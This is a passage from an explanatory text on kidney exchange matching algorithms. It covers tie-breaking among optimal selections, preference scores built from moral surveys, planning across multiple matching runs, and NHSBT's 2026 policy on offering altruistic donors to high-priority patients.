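Several selections may tie for the most transplants while helping different patients. The solver returns one of them, and proving that it is optimal doesn't justify choosing it over the others. Tom Demeulemeester and colleagues found in 2025 that a general-purpose solver doesn't return all optimal selections with equal probability, so a patient's chances can depend on software details that nobody chose for ethical reasons. One remedy is to list all the optimal selections and draw one at random, though there may be very many.

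Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, proposed using people's moral judgements instead. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They then turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers patient i to patient j is

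s_i / (s_i + s_j).

For example, if one patient scores 3 and another scores 1, people are expected to prefer the first 75% of the time. The program uses the scores only to choose between selections that are already optimal, so they never reduced the number of transplants in that run.

The scores still affect who gets a transplant. In simulations, they made the most difference to pairs with "underdemanded" blood groups, such as a group O patient with a group A donor. Many patients can't use a group A kidney, and a group O patient can accept only a group O kidney. In the British scheme, the patient got a transplant in 31% of such pairs between 2021 and 2025, compared with 72% of pairs with the blood groups reversed. A poster by Freedman and colleagues reports that the order of the scores mattered but the size of the differences between them did not.

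This makes the method less sensitive to exactly how strongly people prefer one patient to another. But it doesn't show that drinking habits should count, because the survey only measures what people think. A programme would still have to decide whether to act on those opinions. Britain's match score settles ties mainly by waiting time and sensitisation, and does not include alcohol use.

### The best selection today and the best over several years

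Patients and donors keep arriving, so optimizing each matching run separately may produce fewer transplants over time than choosing differently in some runs. Altruistic donors with blood group O are especially useful because patients of every blood group can receive their kidneys. If the program uses one for a short chain in January, it can't use that donor for a longer chain in April.

In 2012, Dickerson and colleagues gave each type of pair or donor a *potential*, an estimate of how much it could contribute if the programme kept it for later. The matching algorithm then maximises the number of transplants minus the potentials of the pairs and donors it uses. Suppose an O-group altruistic donor has a potential of 2.2 and everyone else has 0. A chain of two transplants scores −0.2, so the donor waits, while a chain of three scores 0.8 and goes ahead. In their simulations, twenty potentials,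 one for each combination of blood groups, were enough to increase total transplants significantly. Margarida Carvalho and colleagues used eighty in a study based on the Canadian programme and also found shorter average waits.

A programme could also run its matching less often, so that each run has more pairs to combine. Some models in which nobody leaves the pool favour a short wait when three-way cycles are possible. Itai Ashlagi and colleagues simulated two American programmes in which people do leave, for example because their health gets worse. They found that frequent matching didn't reduce the share of patients who got a transplant, and that infrequent matching could lose easy-to-match pairs.

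Results like these depend heavily on their assumptions. In some American chains, the last donor waits and starts a new chain in a later run. Sommer Gentry and colleagues concluded that this reduced the total number of transplants because some donors would change their minds, while Ashlagi and colleagues concluded that it increased the total. The two groups suggested that differences between their simulations probably caused the disagreement. An exact solver can prove which answer is best for today's pool, but no similar proof is possible for patients who haven't registered yet.

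### Choices that come before the computation

If the solver works correctly, it proves that its selection is the best for one run, given people's earlier decisions about which exchanges to allow and how to rank selections.

The limit on cycle length is one such decision. David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley found with real British data that allowing cycles of four could increase the number of transplants. Another decision is whether to maximise the number of transplants or something else. Kristiaan Glorie and colleagues studied what would happen if the Dutch programme maximised quality-adjusted life years, which measure how long patients live and how well. The programme would perform at most one fewer transplant a year, and the patients it selected would gain significantly more quality-adjusted life years.

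The hardest recent choice in Britain concerns patients who have little chance in any matching run. Only 3 of the 96 most highly sensitised patients registered between 2021 and 2025 got a transplant through the scheme, compared with 57% of the least sensitised. For years NHSBT offered each altruistic donor's kidney first to high-priority patients on the national waiting list, who are very hard to match or have waited a long time. It entered the donor in the matching run only if none of these patients was suitable.

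In 2024 NHSBT changed how it measures matching difficulty, and many more altruistic donors then matched high-priority patients. NHSBT's *Offering of Non-Directed Altruistic Donors to Tier A Recipients*, a paper from January 2026, shows what followed:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donors | 63 | 65 |
| Gave to a high-priority patient | 7 | 26 |
| Started a chain | 42 | 24 |
| Patients who received a kidney as a result | 129 | 105 |

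Two more donors helped 24 fewer patients. But the high-priority patients who received these kidneys between 2020 and 2025 had a median sensitisation of 93% and had waited a median of 1,826 days, compared with 2% and 469 days for the first patients in chains. Someone who cares only about the number of transplants should put every altruistic donor in the matching run. Someone who thinks that the worst-off patients have a stronger claim can reasonably accept fewer transplants, but must still decide how many fewer.

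The paper gave NHSBT's Kidney Advisory Group three options to vote on: keeping the rule, ending it, or applying it before only some runs. Under the April 2026 policy, high-priority patients get the first offer only before the January and July runs. In April and October, every altruistic donor goes straight into the matching run. The group will review the arrangement in February 2027.
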